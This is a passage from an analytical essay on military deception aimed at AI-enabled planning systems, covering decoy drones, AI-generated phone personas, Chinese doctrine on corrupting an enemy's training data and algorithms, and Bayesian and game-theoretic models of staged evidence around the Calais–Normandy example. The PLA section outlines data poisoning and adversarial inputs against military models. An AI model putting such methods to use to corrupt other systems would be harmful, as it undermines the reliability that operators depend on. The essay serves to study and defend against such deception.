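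Some decoys also collect information. In Ukrinform's *Enemy now using more decoy drones than Shaheds*, a Ukrainian expert, Kovalenko, says the drones help Russia locate radars and missile batteries when they react to the drones. Russia has also put false features on real weapons. After a Shahed with a real air-to-air missile appeared in late 2025, Russian crews began fitting mock-up missiles to others, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*. A classifier could correctly label such a drone as a Shahed but misjudge its threat to aircraft.

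None of this shows that the decoys fool software in particular. Maurin, who fought in Ukraine and now runs a company that makes decoys, has a commercial reason to claim that they do, but he writes, "The effect on automated classifiers is my proposal, not an observed result." He expects that a system trained on confirmed examples of a new decoy will recognise it after a period of first exposure. A decoy that fails may still use up analysts' attention, though this is also a hypothesis.

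The period of first exposure may recur often because the drones keep changing. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, and that the share Ukraine shot down fell. The fall had more to do with speed than with mistaken labels, but a classifier trained on the spring's drones would have faced a different mix by August. Software probably does better than a tired radar crew against a decoy already in its training data, but it has no obvious advantage against a new one until someone has inspected the wreckage and corrected the labels.

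### Radio and phones

Radio is the easiest channel to fake, since the deceiver produces the signal. On the night of 5 January 2025, Maurin was in a command post at Pokrovsk and didn't know whether a nearby trench was still in friendly hands. Knowing that the Russians were listening, he pretended over the radio to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone's heat camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker with an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, to search the position. With only a radio call, the Ukrainians had learned who held the trench. However, this deception worked on people rather than an AI planner, and at the scale of a platoon.

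An AI planner can transcribe and compare every intercepted radio call, while a human staff listens to a sample. This advantage also exposes the planner to flooding. Mulligan imagines a country that produces ten fake calls a day for every call worth intercepting, all indistinguishable from real ones. The planner could not separate them by listening more closely, but someone inside the building might know which calls had taken place, even without knowing what anyone said.

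Phones constantly give off data about their location and identity. From this an enemy can learn a unit's routine, notice a departure from it, and find a sensitive building because phones cluster there or suddenly go silent. Switching off every phone therefore doesn't hide a headquarters. In September 2026 the Pentagon asked small companies to design a portable box in which AI "personas" generate phone signals like those of real people (Military Times' *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated personalities for decoy cellphones* (2026)). Each box should imitate at least two people, and eventually four or more. The boxes are meant to defeat ordinary traffic analysis at first, and eventually behavioural tracking by advanced AI.

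This is a request for a design, so nobody yet knows whether such a box would work. The request does show that American planners expect enemy software, rather than enemy officers, to examine the phone data. No human staff could follow the daily movements of a million phones. An AI planner is much better placed to do so, which also makes it the only kind of planner that a false pattern in those movements could mislead.

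### Open-source text and human agents

News and social media are the easiest channel to corrupt because anyone can publish. The Intercept (2024) described a procurement document in which the US Joint Special Operations Command asked for fake internet users with photographs, "selfie video" and matching false backgrounds that social media algorithms would not detect. In 2022, Meta and Twitter removed a network of fake accounts that US Central Command had been running, some of them with computer-generated profile pictures.

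Other American officials now worry about the reverse problem. In Tucker's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026), they describe the information environment as "much less transparent" than in the past. A Ukrainian summary of the article, InternetUA's *Військові США більше не знають, чому вірити* (2026), adds that Admiral Frank Bradley, who commands US special operations forces, said AI hoaxes had reached his own headquarters. He also said AI analysis and well-coordinated intelligence made possible the April rescue of an F-15 pilot shot down behind enemy lines. The two remarks are compatible, because combining thousands of sources works well until someone fabricates some of them.

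The origin of a story also becomes harder to see as other outlets repeat it. Meier's example is a Soviet operation that planted a story in an Indian newspaper in 1983 claiming that the US Army had created AIDS. Newspapers in Africa and South America picked it up, two East German biologists supplied a false scientific paper in 1986, and an American television network mentioned the claim in 1987. Each repetition made the story look better supported. An AI planner can read all these outlets in all their languages, which no staff can do. It can also trace a story to its first appearance if its database keeps dates and links, but if the database holds only the text, the planner has reports from five continents that look independent.

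Human agents are the slowest channel to corrupt, but AI is speeding this up. Two men spent years writing Garbo's false reports. Mulligan warns that an agent who wants to keep getting paid can now give a language model the names of colleagues, the structure of the office and past reports, and receive plausible new intelligence. The agent can also add photographs and documents, which once required an intelligence service's help. A model can't quickly produce a record of true reports that events later confirm, which is what earned Garbo the Germans' trust.

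An AI planner is probably less able than a human staff to judge an agent, because much of the evidence, such as how the agent behaved at the last meeting, may never enter a database. The planner is better at checking consistency. A program with access to every file might have flagged as suspicious that British direction finders failed to catch a spy who transmitted for two hours. Mulligan cites a laboratory model that distinguished liars from truth-tellers by their faces with 98 per cent accuracy, though he expects it to do much worse in the field. He argues that human sources will become more valuable as electronic ones fill with fakes. A former case officer could be expected to argue this, but his example of the false phone calls supports him. An agent can contradict a staged radio net, which additional radio receivers cannot do.

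### From a label to a premise

A mistake in one channel matters more when later programs treat it as fact. Writing in 2020 for the Australian defence site The Forge, Jacob Simpson described how each program in the planning chain works from the output of the one before it, so an error at any step passes into every later step.

Simpson thought the interpretation step was the most vulnerable. Such a system learns the normal level of activity, such as how many transport flights leave an air base each day, and raises an alert when the number jumps. An enemy who discovered the threshold could stay below it, or gradually raise the normal level until a real build-up triggered no alert. He also argued that such systems would not understand the context of what they observed, which was fair for the classifiers of the time. Current language models can discuss why a unit might be where it is, but they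 still start from the labels they are given.

The loss of confidence is easy to show with invented numbers. Suppose a classifier is 70 per cent sure that a group of vehicles are tanks. If they are, there is a 60 per cent chance that they belong to a full battalion, and if so, a 50 per cent chance that the battalion is preparing to attack. The probability of the whole story is:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21

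A summary might read "an armoured battalion is preparing to attack", which presents a possibility scored at 0.21 as fact. If the summary then goes to a simulator like the one in COA-GPT, which treats every unit's position as known, the score is lost for good. Human staffs also drop caveats as reports go up the chain, but an officer who doubts a summary can telephone the person who wrote it. A program can make a similar check only if its designers kept the original score and image attached to the claim.

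Watson (2026) writes in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* that algorithms increasingly determine which information is visible and which signals stand out before anyone exercises judgement. A commander sees the results after this filtering. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that failures in these systems can lead to misidentified targets or unintended escalation even when a person is formally in control. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* similarly warns of cascading errors. Both discuss system failures in general rather than campaign-level deception, but an error staged by an enemy would spread through these systems in the same way and, unlike an accidental one, would be chosen for its effect.

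*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) describes another drawback of one shared picture, "algorithmic monoculture", which is the loss of different viewpoints when everyone relies on the same models. Rommel's inference from where the Allies drove off German aircraft is an example of the reasoning that could be lost. A fused picture built from the photographs that came back would have left out the flights that produced none. Designers could add such information, but they would first have to think of it as evidence.

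### Chinese plans for an enemy's AI

Many armies now have systems that an enemy might want to mislead. Bresnick and Probasco's *The Data Is the Target* (2026) lists the United States, Russia, China and Israel as users of AI decision support, and adds that Iran has reportedly used commercial models to find American bases. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) treats the enemy's AI as a set of targets, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*.

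Writers in the newspaper *PLA Daily* argued in May 2025 that the most reliable method is to attack three things at once:

- **Data:** feed the enemy junk and corrupted examples, and change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors.
- **Algorithms:** exploit a model's weak points with specially made inputs, and manoeuvre in ways that break the patterns it has learned.
- **Computing power:** strike data centres and communication links, or flood the spectrum with noise until the enemy's computers fall behind.

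Disguising a vehicle or moving unexpectedly is deception, but corrupting training examples is tampering and bombing a data centre is an ordinary attack. Most of the deceptive measures target the "see" stage, where the enemy's system identifies objects. The PLA writing that Defense One describes contains much less about leading an AI planner to a particular false conclusion about a campaign, as the Allies did with the German staff.

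The best-known exercise has the same limit. At the Zhurihe training ground in the Gobi Desert, a Blue force using AI-assisted targeting fired at night on Red's artillery and appeared to destroy it. When Blue began to move its guns, the exercise controllers announced that it had already lost more than half of its firing units. Red had set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units, and Blue's shots had given away its positions. The account comes from the winning commander and doesn't show whether the software, the sensors or the officers made the mistake, and the same trick could have worked without AI, on gunners with binoculars.

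PLA writers seem just as worried about their own side. In April 2025 *PLA Daily* warned that commanders could become dependent on technology, and proposed adding deception to simulations so that officers practise overruling bad advice. Chinese companies also sell deception equipment, including full-size inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts.

### Surprise under heavy surveillance

Two recent operations achieved surprise despite surveillance by satellites, drones and phones. Michael Posey and Chase Metcalf, who teach at the US Army War College, discuss both in Small Wars Journal's *Deception on the Transparent Battlefield* (2025).

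Before Ukraine invaded the Russian region of Kursk on 6 August 2024, it tried to keep Russia from reacting. Only a handful of senior officers helped plan the attack. Ukrainian messages stressed that the army could not attack before 2025, which fitted what Moscow already thought. Units moved to the border under the pretext of training or exchanging equipment. Ukraine had raided the area before, and rumours of a Russian offensive there gave the troops another reason to be there. When the attack began, air defences and jamming stopped Russian commanders from seeing what was happening.

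Kursk is good evidence that a force can assemble near a watched border without provoking a response. It is weaker evidence that deception alone can achieve this, because Ukraine also relied on secrecy and jamming, and Russia held the border with weak forces. An AI planner could have compared vehicle counts from week to week and flagged the increase. It would then have needed a reason to interpret the increase as "invasion" rather than "training", "raid" or "defence", which were more common. Jamming raises a separate problem, because a planner that records a lack of reports from a sector as a lack of activity will rate the threat lowest where the enemy is hiding something.

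The second case is the American attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Posey and Metcalf say only that deception kept Iran from knowing where and when the B-2 bombers would strike. General Dan Caine, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, outlined the deception the next morning. One group of bombers flew west over the Pacific as a decoy, while the seven that would attack flew east with minimal communications. Flight trackers noticed the western group, and news organisations reported that B-2s were heading for Guam.

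Those reports were true. A perfect classifier would have correctly labelled the western aircraft as B-2s, and a language model would have accurately summarised the news. The mistake was to assume that these were the bombers that mattered. The United States has only about twenty B-2s, so a planner that kept count could have flagged that the rest were unaccounted for. A machine could easily make this check, which a staff under pressure might forget.

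Nobody has published Iranian records, however, so it is unclear whether any Iranian officer followed the westward flight or drew a conclusion from it. The attack might have succeeded without a decoy, because Israel had been destroying Iran's air defences for more than a week and the B-2 is hard to detect on radar. The White House had also announced two days earlier that the president would decide within two weeks, which may have done more than the decoy to suggest that there was still time.

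In Posey and Metcalf's older example, from before the ground attack of February 1991, Iraqi observers saw fuel convoys, bridging equipment and new tents in the west, where the main American force was gathering. Their superiors wrongly explained these away as routine because they expected an attack on Kuwait from the south and from the sea. Software would have recorded every convoy and kept reporting them. Whether the reports would have changed its estimate depends on how much weight it gave them against the evidence pointing to the coast.

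### Could anyone stage Fortitude now?

A wholly invented army group would be far harder to stage today than in 1944. German intelligence then relied on a few agents whom the Allies controlled, radio operators who heard what the Allies broadcast, and pilots whom the Allies could shoot down. Commercial satellites would now photograph the empty camps every few days. The deceiver would also have to fake the traces that hundreds of thousands of real soldiers would leave in phone networks and in the deliveries and spending of nearby towns.

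Each of the Pentagon's proposed phone decoys would imitate two to four personas, so imitating the phones of one division of 15,000 people would take between 3,750 and 7,500 decoys. Eleven divisions would need roughly 40,000 to 80,000. The real number might be smaller because a modern army restricts its soldiers' phones, but someone would still have to move the decoys every day to match the dummy vehicles, the radio traffic and the trains. An AI planner that compared all these would be well placed to find a mismatch. Robots may reduce the labour. *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that deception is becoming a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the US Army's new concept of operations.

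A deception is also harder to maintain the longer it has to last, because each extra day gives the enemy's sensors another chance to detect an inconsistency. The decoy flight over the Pacific had to hold up for less than a day, while Fortitude had to hold up for six weeks after the landing.

However, Fortitude also misrepresented where real divisions were and where they would land, and that method has held up better. In 1991 the coalition kept Iraq's attention on the coast with a real Marine force that openly rehearsed landings, and the bombers that flew west in 2025 were also real. A deceiver whose opponent has satellites and phone data would do best to use real units and lie about their purpose, because those sources reveal the least about purpose.

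## How a planner should weigh evidence that may be staged

Satellites and phone data can show that an army is gathering opposite Calais, but a planner still has to work out why it is there. Bayes' rule is the exact rule for this kind of inference. In a simplified version of the 1944 problem, its answer changes greatly with the chance that the enemy staged what the sensors saw, and the sensors can't measure that chance.

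### Four signs of a landing at Calais

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds. If a planner gives Calais a probability of 0.6 and Normandy 0.4, the odds on Calais are 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. Every piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable it is under one hypothesis than under the other. The rule is a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

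Suppose the planner starts with a prior of 0.6 for Calais because it is the shorter crossing, and watches for four signs: radio traffic in Kent, landing craft in nearby harbours, an agent's report of troops there, and heavy bombing around Calais. Each sign appears with probability 0.6 if Calais is the target and 0.2 if Normandy is, so each has a likelihood ratio of 3.

All four signs appear. If they are genuine and independent, the planner can multiply their ratios to get 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. The odds on Calais rise to 1.5 × 81 = 121.5, which is a probability of 0.99. Signs are independent if, for a given target, the appearance of one doesn't make the others any more likely. That is a reasonable assumption if the signs are four unconnected accidents, but a poor one if the same deception planner arranged them all.

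### The deception hypothesis

Suppose the planner now allows for a 5 per cent chance that an enemy bound for Normandy would stage the signs. This is the deception hypothesis, the possibility, with an explicit probability attached, that the enemy staged the evidence. A competent stager gets all four signs to appear together with probability 0.9. The planner needs to know how probable the whole set is in each case:

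- **If Calais is the target:** 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.130
- **If Normandy is the target:** 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.047

The likelihood ratio for the four signs together falls from 81 to about 2.8, which makes the odds on Calais 4.2 and the probability 0.81. If the landing is at Normandy, the signs have a probability of 0.047, and almost all of that comes from the possibility of staging. Four honest coincidences are so rare (about one chance in 600) that even an unlikely deception is a better explanation. The planner's probability for a Normandy landing with staged signs rises from 0.02 before the signs appear to 0.19 afterwards.

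The answer is very sensitive to the chance of staging:

| Chance that an enemy bound for Normandy stages the signs | Probability of Calais once all four appear |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 5 per cent | 0.81 |
| 14 per cent | 0.60 |
| 30 per cent | 0.42 |

If the chance of staging is 14 per cent, seeing all four signs of an attack on Calais leaves the planner at its prior. At 30 per cent, the same signs make an attack on Calais less likely than the prior. Under these assumptions, a genuine build-up would show all four signs only 13 per cent of the time, because real preparations are patchy and some go unseen, while a stager would show all four 90 per cent of the time.

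A careful deceiver would know this and leave some signs out, so a planner can't rely on the enemy to stage too many. If the stager copied the pattern of a real build-up exactly, including its gaps, the four signs would raise the planner's probability for Calais to 0.96 given a 5 per cent chance of staging, and to 0.83 given a 30 per cent chance. Suspecting a perfect copy can only limit how far the planner's belief rises.

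Suspicion can also cause false alarms. The planner that assumes 30 per cent reaches 0.42 whether the army in Kent is false or real, and if the army is real, the planner has wrongly discounted good evidence.

A planner that thinks 5 and 30 per cent equally plausible can use the average, 17.5 per cent, and arrive at 0.55. Leaving the figure out because nobody knows it is the same as setting it to zero, which is an extreme assumption.

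### When more evidence stops helping

An AI planner's main advantage over a human staff is that it can use far more reports. Here is what happens to the estimate as the number of signs grows, again with a 5 per cent chance of staging and a stager who gets every sign to appear 90 per cent of the time:

| Signs seen, all pointing to Calais | Planner that assumes honesty | Planner that allows for staging |
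|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.999 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 0.9999 | 0.36 |

The trusting planner grows more confident with every report. The other planner is most confident after two signs, then loses confidence as the unbroken agreement becomes harder to explain without deception. With a careful deceiver, the probability would level off instead of falling. If the deceiver copies the genuine pattern and stages with probability s, the combined evidence from channels it controls cannot have a likelihood ratio above 1/s. When s is 5 per cent, that limit is 20, and the probability of Calais can never exceed 0.97, however many of these reports come in.

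Staged evidence is one kind of correlated evidence, which can also arise without an enemy. If five newspapers copy a story from a sixth, the copies appear whether the story is true or false, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the planner's estimate. A planner that treats the six reports as independent counts one report six times. This mistake is worse when the evidence is staged, because the common source is hostile and has picked the story.

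Evidence that the deceiver can't arrange is more useful. Suppose the planner has seen three signs of a landing and puts the probability that it is real at 0.86. A fourth sign from a channel the deceiver controls lowers the estimate to 0.81. Suppose the planner instead checks a channel outside the deceiver's reach, where a staged landing would produce the sign only as often as chance would. Seeing the sign there raises the estimate to 0.95, and not seeing it lowers the estimate to 0.75. In this example, one independent channel is more useful than any number of extra reports from channels the deceiver controls, but the planner can use this only if it knows which channels share a source.

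### A hypothesis that nobody included

If a planner starts by giving staging a probability of exactly zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero. The trusting planner in the table therefore rules out staging even after seeing all eight signs. It assigns the remaining 0.0001 to a Normandy landing in which nothing was staged and all eight signs were coincidences.

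Programmers have left out the possibility of staged evidence before. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) describes CADET, an American battle-planning program from the mid-2000s that turned a commander's outline into a detailed brigade plan of up to 500 actions in about 20 seconds. For each friendly action, it looked up a likely enemy reaction and a counter to that reaction. Nine field-grade officers blindly graded its plans against those of human staffs in five scenarios. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 out of 10 and the staffs' plans 4.4, a difference well within random variation. A CADET plan took 0.4 hours of human work, compared with about 16 hours for a staff plan.

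The experienced officers who graded the program's work blind never felt that it paid too little attention to the enemy. Yet Kott and Ownby write that nothing in the program explicitly reasoned about deception or concealment. They list "deception discovery" as one of three central tasks for software of this kind, between recognising the enemy's plan and forming one's own. It is worrying that the grading didn't reveal this gap, because an army might well test a planner the same way today.

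Current language models can discuss deception at length, but that is not the same as including its probability in every estimate. If a model mentions that the evidence may be staged and then recommends guarding Calais because of the weight of reporting, it has in effect set that probability to zero.

### Geist's case for the deceiver

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who expects AI to thicken the fog of war, sees a fundamental difficulty in deciding where the figure should come from. His book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* is about nuclear forces and whether AI will let one state find all of another's missiles and submarines, but the reasoning applies to any planner that must rely on what the enemy lets it see. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review for the Arms Control Association, sets out two parts of Geist's argument.

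To make sense of reports of uncertain quality, a planner needs a theory of which ones to ignore or discount. That theory has to come from outside the reports, because any data that could settle the matter would also be of uncertain quality. In the Calais example, the theory is the figure of 5 or 30 per cent, which further radio intercepts from Kent cannot provide.

The other part is about computation. Many different situations on the ground could produce the same set of sensor readings. Extra sensors rule some of them out, but each new reading must also fit with all the others, and Geist argues that the work grows faster than anyone can add computers. With 20 camps that may each be real or false there are about a million combinations, and with 40 there are about a trillion. A good program doesn't check them one at a time, but Geist claims that in the hardest cases no program will finish soon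 enough to be useful. In 1996 General Ronald Fogelman, then head of the US Air Force, predicted that in the first quarter of the new century it would be possible to find, track and target anything that moves on the surface of the earth. Near the end of that period, Ukraine was still able to assemble an invasion force opposite Kursk.

Geist also believes that AI helps the hider more than the seeker. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) point out in *Military Deception: AI's Killer App?* that armies have usually planned deceptions haphazardly, and that commanders have hesitated to commit resources to a trick that is worse than useless if the enemy sees through it. Machine learning could make the planning systematic. An army has complete data on its own forces and can train software to imitate them, while the enemy has to learn what those forces look like from noisy and possibly false observations. The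 army can also add artificial flaws to its genuine radio traffic, so the enemy has no clean examples for training a detector. Geist and Blumenthal call these automated deception planners "fog of war machines".

According to a review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty* in Insight Turkey, Geist recommends "engineered multistability", which means arranging matters so that every reading supports several contradictory interpretations and the enemy can confirm none of them. This is ambiguity-increasing deception, carried out continuously by machines. The phrase "fog of war machines" has since entered legal debate, where Corn asks when an army that uses one becomes responsible for civilians who die because the enemy struck a false location. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* presents several competing views, including the hopeful side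 of Geist's argument, that nuclear deterrence may hold because AI helps to hide forces.

The point about unreliable data applies equally to AI planners and human staffs. Rundstedt also needed a theory of which reports to discount, and his was bad. The point about computation concerns perfect knowledge of the battlefield, and Lin qualifies it in two ways. Complexity theory describes the worst case, and many battlefields may be ordinary cases that a program handles well. A program may also find an approximate answer with far less computation than an exact one, and with a known limit on the error, if its simplifying assumptions are right. An intelligent enemy will try to create the worst case and break the assumptions, but it will also have to make dozens of false signals agree with one another and with everything real, which is hard.

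Only the advantage in data is specific to machines. Lin notes that a state can test its countermeasures on simulators of the attack it fears, while the attacker plans without knowing how the other side will respond. A deceiver that can build or steal something close to the enemy's planner can rehearse the deception on it, which the British could not do with Hitler. Neither Lin nor Geist and Blumenthal offer a test of how well such rehearsals would carry over to the real system.

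### The enemy chooses the chance of staging

One good answer to Geist doesn't depend on better sensors or faster computers. A planner can decide where to put an army without knowing whether the enemy is lying, as long as the decision turns out tolerably either way. Game theory can sometimes supply such a decision.

The Bayesian example assumed a 5 per cent chance that the enemy would stage the signs before a Normandy landing. It wrongly treated this figure as a fact about the world, like the frequency of fog in June, when the enemy chooses it after thinking about the planner. Suppose the planner assumes 5 per cent, puts the probability of a Calais landing at 0.81 when it sees the signs, and guards Calais. An enemy who knows this will stage the signs every time it means to land in Normandy. If the planner corrects its figure to 100 per cent, the same four signs put the probability of Calais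 at 0.18, and the planner guards Normandy. The enemy can then prepare openly for Calais and land there unopposed.

No fixed estimate of how likely evidence is to be staged will stay reliable, and past frequencies are a poor guide, because an enemy that learns what the planner relies on has good reason to act differently. Defense One reports that the Chinese army is teaching troops to "fight the model as much as the soldier", so a planner facing that army can't assume that staging is rare.

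### A defence that ignores the signs

Consider a game with one attacker and one defender. Each picks a place without seeing the other's choice, and the numbers are the attacker's gain, which is also the defender's loss:

| | Defender guards Calais | Defender guards Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker lands at Calais** | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Attacker lands in Normandy** | 1 | 0 |

An undefended Calais is worth more because it is closer to England and to the Ruhr. Being predictable would hurt either side, so each should choose at random, with carefully set odds.

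Let the defender guard Calais with probability q. Landing at Calais then gains the attacker 1.5 × (1 − q) on average, and landing in Normandy gains 1 × q. If one of these were larger, the attacker would always choose it, so the defender does best to make them equal:

1.5 × (1 − q) = q, which gives q = 0.6

The attacker reasons in the same way. If it lands at Calais with probability p, a defender at Calais loses 1 × (1 − p) on average and a defender in Normandy loses 1.5 × p. These are equal at p = 0.4. The attacker therefore lands at Calais 40 per cent of the time, the defender guards Calais 60 per cent of the time, and the attacker's average gain is 0.6, which economists call the value of the game.

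Suppose the attacker can also use a false army, double agents or any other deception. A defender who fully believes the false signs guards Calais every time, so the attacker lands in Normandy and gains 1. A defender who ignores the signs and keeps to the 60 per cent rule loses only 0.6 on average, whichever beach the attacker picks. The rule therefore removes the attacker's entire gain from deception, which is up to 0.4, without the defender having to detect it.

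In the same game, a planner that does use evidence loses 1.5 if it guards Normandy and the landing comes at Calais, and 1 if it guards Calais and the landing comes in Normandy. It should therefore guard Calais whenever it gives Calais a probability above 0.4. The suspicious planner that reached 0.42 should still guard Calais, even though it thinks Normandy is the more likely target. Doubting the signs is a separate decision from acting against them, and commanders can easily confuse the two.

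All this is a serious reply to Geist, but it depends on the payoff table being right. Suppose the planner believes an undefended Calais is worth 1.5 when it is really worth 3. It guards Calais 60 per cent of the time, so an attacker who lands there gains 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 on average. With the correct payoffs, the planner would have held the attacker to 0.75. A deceiver who can't mislead the planner about where the landing will come can still try to mislead it about what each landing would be worth, by faking the number of its divisions or landing craft, as Garbo did with his 75 divisions in 1944. The planner also can't account for targets missing from the table, just as it can't come to believe a hypothesis to which it has assigned a probability of zero.

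Generals may also object to choosing an army's position at random. Splitting the force 60 to 40 between two places gives the same expected loss as a random choice with those odds, if the loss at each place shrinks in proportion to the force present. In many real battles it doesn't, and an army that is too weak in both places can lose both.

### Why the Allies pretended it would be Calais

In the standard theory of this game, the defender ignores every free message about the attacker's plans, and both sides randomize 60–40 between the two sites. If a message told the defender anything true, the defender would use it against the attacker, so the attacker would stop sending it. In practice, defenders do respond to messages, and deceivers go to great trouble to send them. A further puzzle is why the Allies, if they expected the Germans to believe them, didn't pretend to be heading for Normandy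 and land at Calais, which was worth more.

Vincent Crawford, an economist who studies how people reason in games they haven't played before, offered an explanation in *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2001; final version published in 2003). He uses the payoffs in the table above, except that he writes *a* for the value of an undefended Calais. Without messages, the value of the game is a/(1 + a), which is 0.58 in his worked example, where *a* is 1.4. He treats the fake army as a message that costs nothing to send and can be either "Calais" or "Normandy".

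He changes the players, most of whom are now "Mortal", his word for people who reason a few steps ahead and stop. A Credulous defender believes the message. A Wily attacker expects that and lies. A Skeptical defender expects the lie and does the opposite of what the message suggests, a still wilier attacker expects that and tells the truth, and so on. However many steps they take, Mortal attackers are either Truthtellers or Liars, and Mortal defenders are either Believers or Inverters. The other players are "Sophisticated" and work out the best reply to the whole mix of players.

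Every Mortal attacker expects its message to work, so every one of them goes for Calais, the richer prize. The Truthtellers announce Calais and the Liars announce Normandy. This gives a Sophisticated defender plenty to reason with:

- **If the message is "Normandy",** it probably comes from a Liar on the way to Calais. Guard Calais.
- **If the message is "Calais",** it comes from a Truthteller on the way to Calais or a Sophisticated attacker on the way to Normandy. Guarding the wrong place costs 1.4 against the Truthteller and only 1 against the Sophisticated attacker. Guard Calais, unless Sophisticated attackers outnumber Truthtellers by more than 1.4 to 1.

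So the Sophisticated defender guards Calais either way, and a Sophisticated attacker can work this out. Suppose 45 per cent of defenders are Believers, 15 per cent Inverters and 40 per cent Sophisticated. These shares are invented, but they fit the model's conditions. Pretending to go to Calais and landing in Normandy succeeds against the Believers and the Sophisticated defenders, for an average gain of 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85. Pretending to go to Normandy and landing at Calais succeeds only against the Believers, and because Calais is worth 1.4 times as much, the average gain is 1.4 × 0.45 = 0.63. With these shares, the Allies' choice was better, even though Normandy was the lesser prize.

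A Sophisticated defender in this model knows that the message may be a trick and lets the trick succeed, because guarding against it would cost more. Suppose 20 per cent of attackers are Truthtellers, 60 per cent Liars and 20 per cent Sophisticated. The average losses are then:

| Defender | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Believer | 1.04 |
| Inverter | 0.28 |
| Sophisticated | 0.20 |
| Anyone who ignores messages and plays the textbook odds | 0.58 |

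The textbook strategy is safe, but it misses much of the gain available against these attackers, most of whom are predictable. Inverters, which assume the opposite of what the evidence suggests, do well only because deceptive attackers are common in this setting.

Crawford finds this pattern when fewer than 58 per cent of defenders are Believers and fewer than 26 per cent of attackers are Sophisticated, assuming that Believers and Liars are each three times as common as their opposites. He thinks these ranges are plausible. When Sophisticated players are common on both sides, their strategies cancel out and everyone, including Mortals, is back at 0.58. Crawford writes in the abstract of *Lying for Strategic Advantage* that rational strategies then "protect all players from exploitation".

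Distrust alone does not protect a planner. Crawford (2005), in *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations*, tells a story from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms* in which the defeated general Cao Cao must choose between an easy main road and the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, lights fires along the Huarong Road and waits there. Cao Cao has read that armies make a show of force where they are weak, so he takes the Huarong Road and walks into the ambush. The fires accurately showed where Kongming was. A planner that had learned from 1944 to assume the opposite of whatever the enemy displays would make the same mistake.

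Crawford cites a good deal of laboratory evidence that people reason this way. In one set of experiments with 88 people and 16 guessing games, 43 people each made choices that closely matched a single way of reasoning. Of those 43, twenty took one step beyond a naive guess about the other player, twelve took two, three took three, and eight played the textbook solution. *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) reviews experiments on messages between people whose interests conflict. Receivers were more trusting, and senders more truthful, than any textbook solution allows. People seem to take in the literal meaning of a message before considering who sent it.

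The model greatly simplifies the history, as Crawford admits. It treats the deception as a message that takes no resources to send, which is a poor fit for an operation that tied up generals, radio operators and bombers. No one can say which of the model's types Hitler was, either. The Germans may have believed the message, or they may have doubted it and then second-guessed that doubt.

### Feints that cost something

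In *Feints*, Hendricks and McAfee (2006) assume the opposite, that misdirection uses up force. The attacker divides its force between two places, one more important than the other. The defender gets an imperfect signal of where the larger part has gone, then divides its own force. Success is measured as the attacker's force minus the defender's at each place, weighted by the place's importance.

The effect of a small diversion depends on how revealing the signal is. Suppose the attacker sends 30 per cent of its force to Calais. If the signal points to Calais more than 30 per cent of the time, the world is "noisy", and a small diversion causes a lot of confusion. Below 30 per cent, the world is "revealing", and small diversions are wasted.

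In a noisy world, the attacker always feints a little and sends most of its force to the real target. Hendricks and McAfee classify Normandy as this kind of case. In a revealing world, the attacker chooses at random between committing everything to the real target and sending more than half of its force to the wrong one.

In the extreme case, the defender always sees correctly which place has the larger force, and only one place matters. If each side has a total strength of 1, the defender does best by putting 0.75 where the larger force is. An all-out attack then sends 1 against 0.75, a margin of 0.25. A sneak attack uses just over half the force as a diversion and sends the rest against the remaining 0.25 of the defence, which also gives a margin of about 0.25. The attacker does equally well either way, so the defender can't tell which attack it is facing, even with perfect sensors.

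Better sensors therefore don't always help the defender. In this example, the attacker's margin is 0.5 when the signal carries almost no information, and it falls to zero as signals get clearer, up to the boundary between noisy and clear signals. Beyond the boundary, clearer signals help the attacker, and the margin climbs back to 0.25, because a diversion only slightly larger than the real attack is now certain to register as the main force. (Hendricks and McAfee prove the steady fall on the noisy side only for a risk-neutral defender.) A defender gains a great deal by moving from the sensors of 1944 to middling ones and may lose some of that gain by moving to excellent ones, though it still does better than it did with the sensors of 1944.

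This fits the feints of 1991 and 2025 rather well, since the first used real Marines and the second used real bombers. Against an enemy with good sensors, a feint has to be large and expensive, and the model predicts that armies will attempt them less often.

Crawford objects that faking an attack in 1944 took few resources compared with the forces involved, and that the model treats Calais and Normandy alike, so the choice of which to fake is left to chance. Hendricks and McAfee reply that Calais was the easier target in an earlier version of their model and the behaviour was essentially the same, with the attacker picking at random. That leaves Crawford's question about the choice of Calais unanswered. His model explains that choice better, while theirs better explains why a defender should look at signals. If feints use up real force, a defender would be wrong to ignore them, because the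 attacker would then stop feinting and the signals would become reliable.

### Planners that compute and planners that imitate

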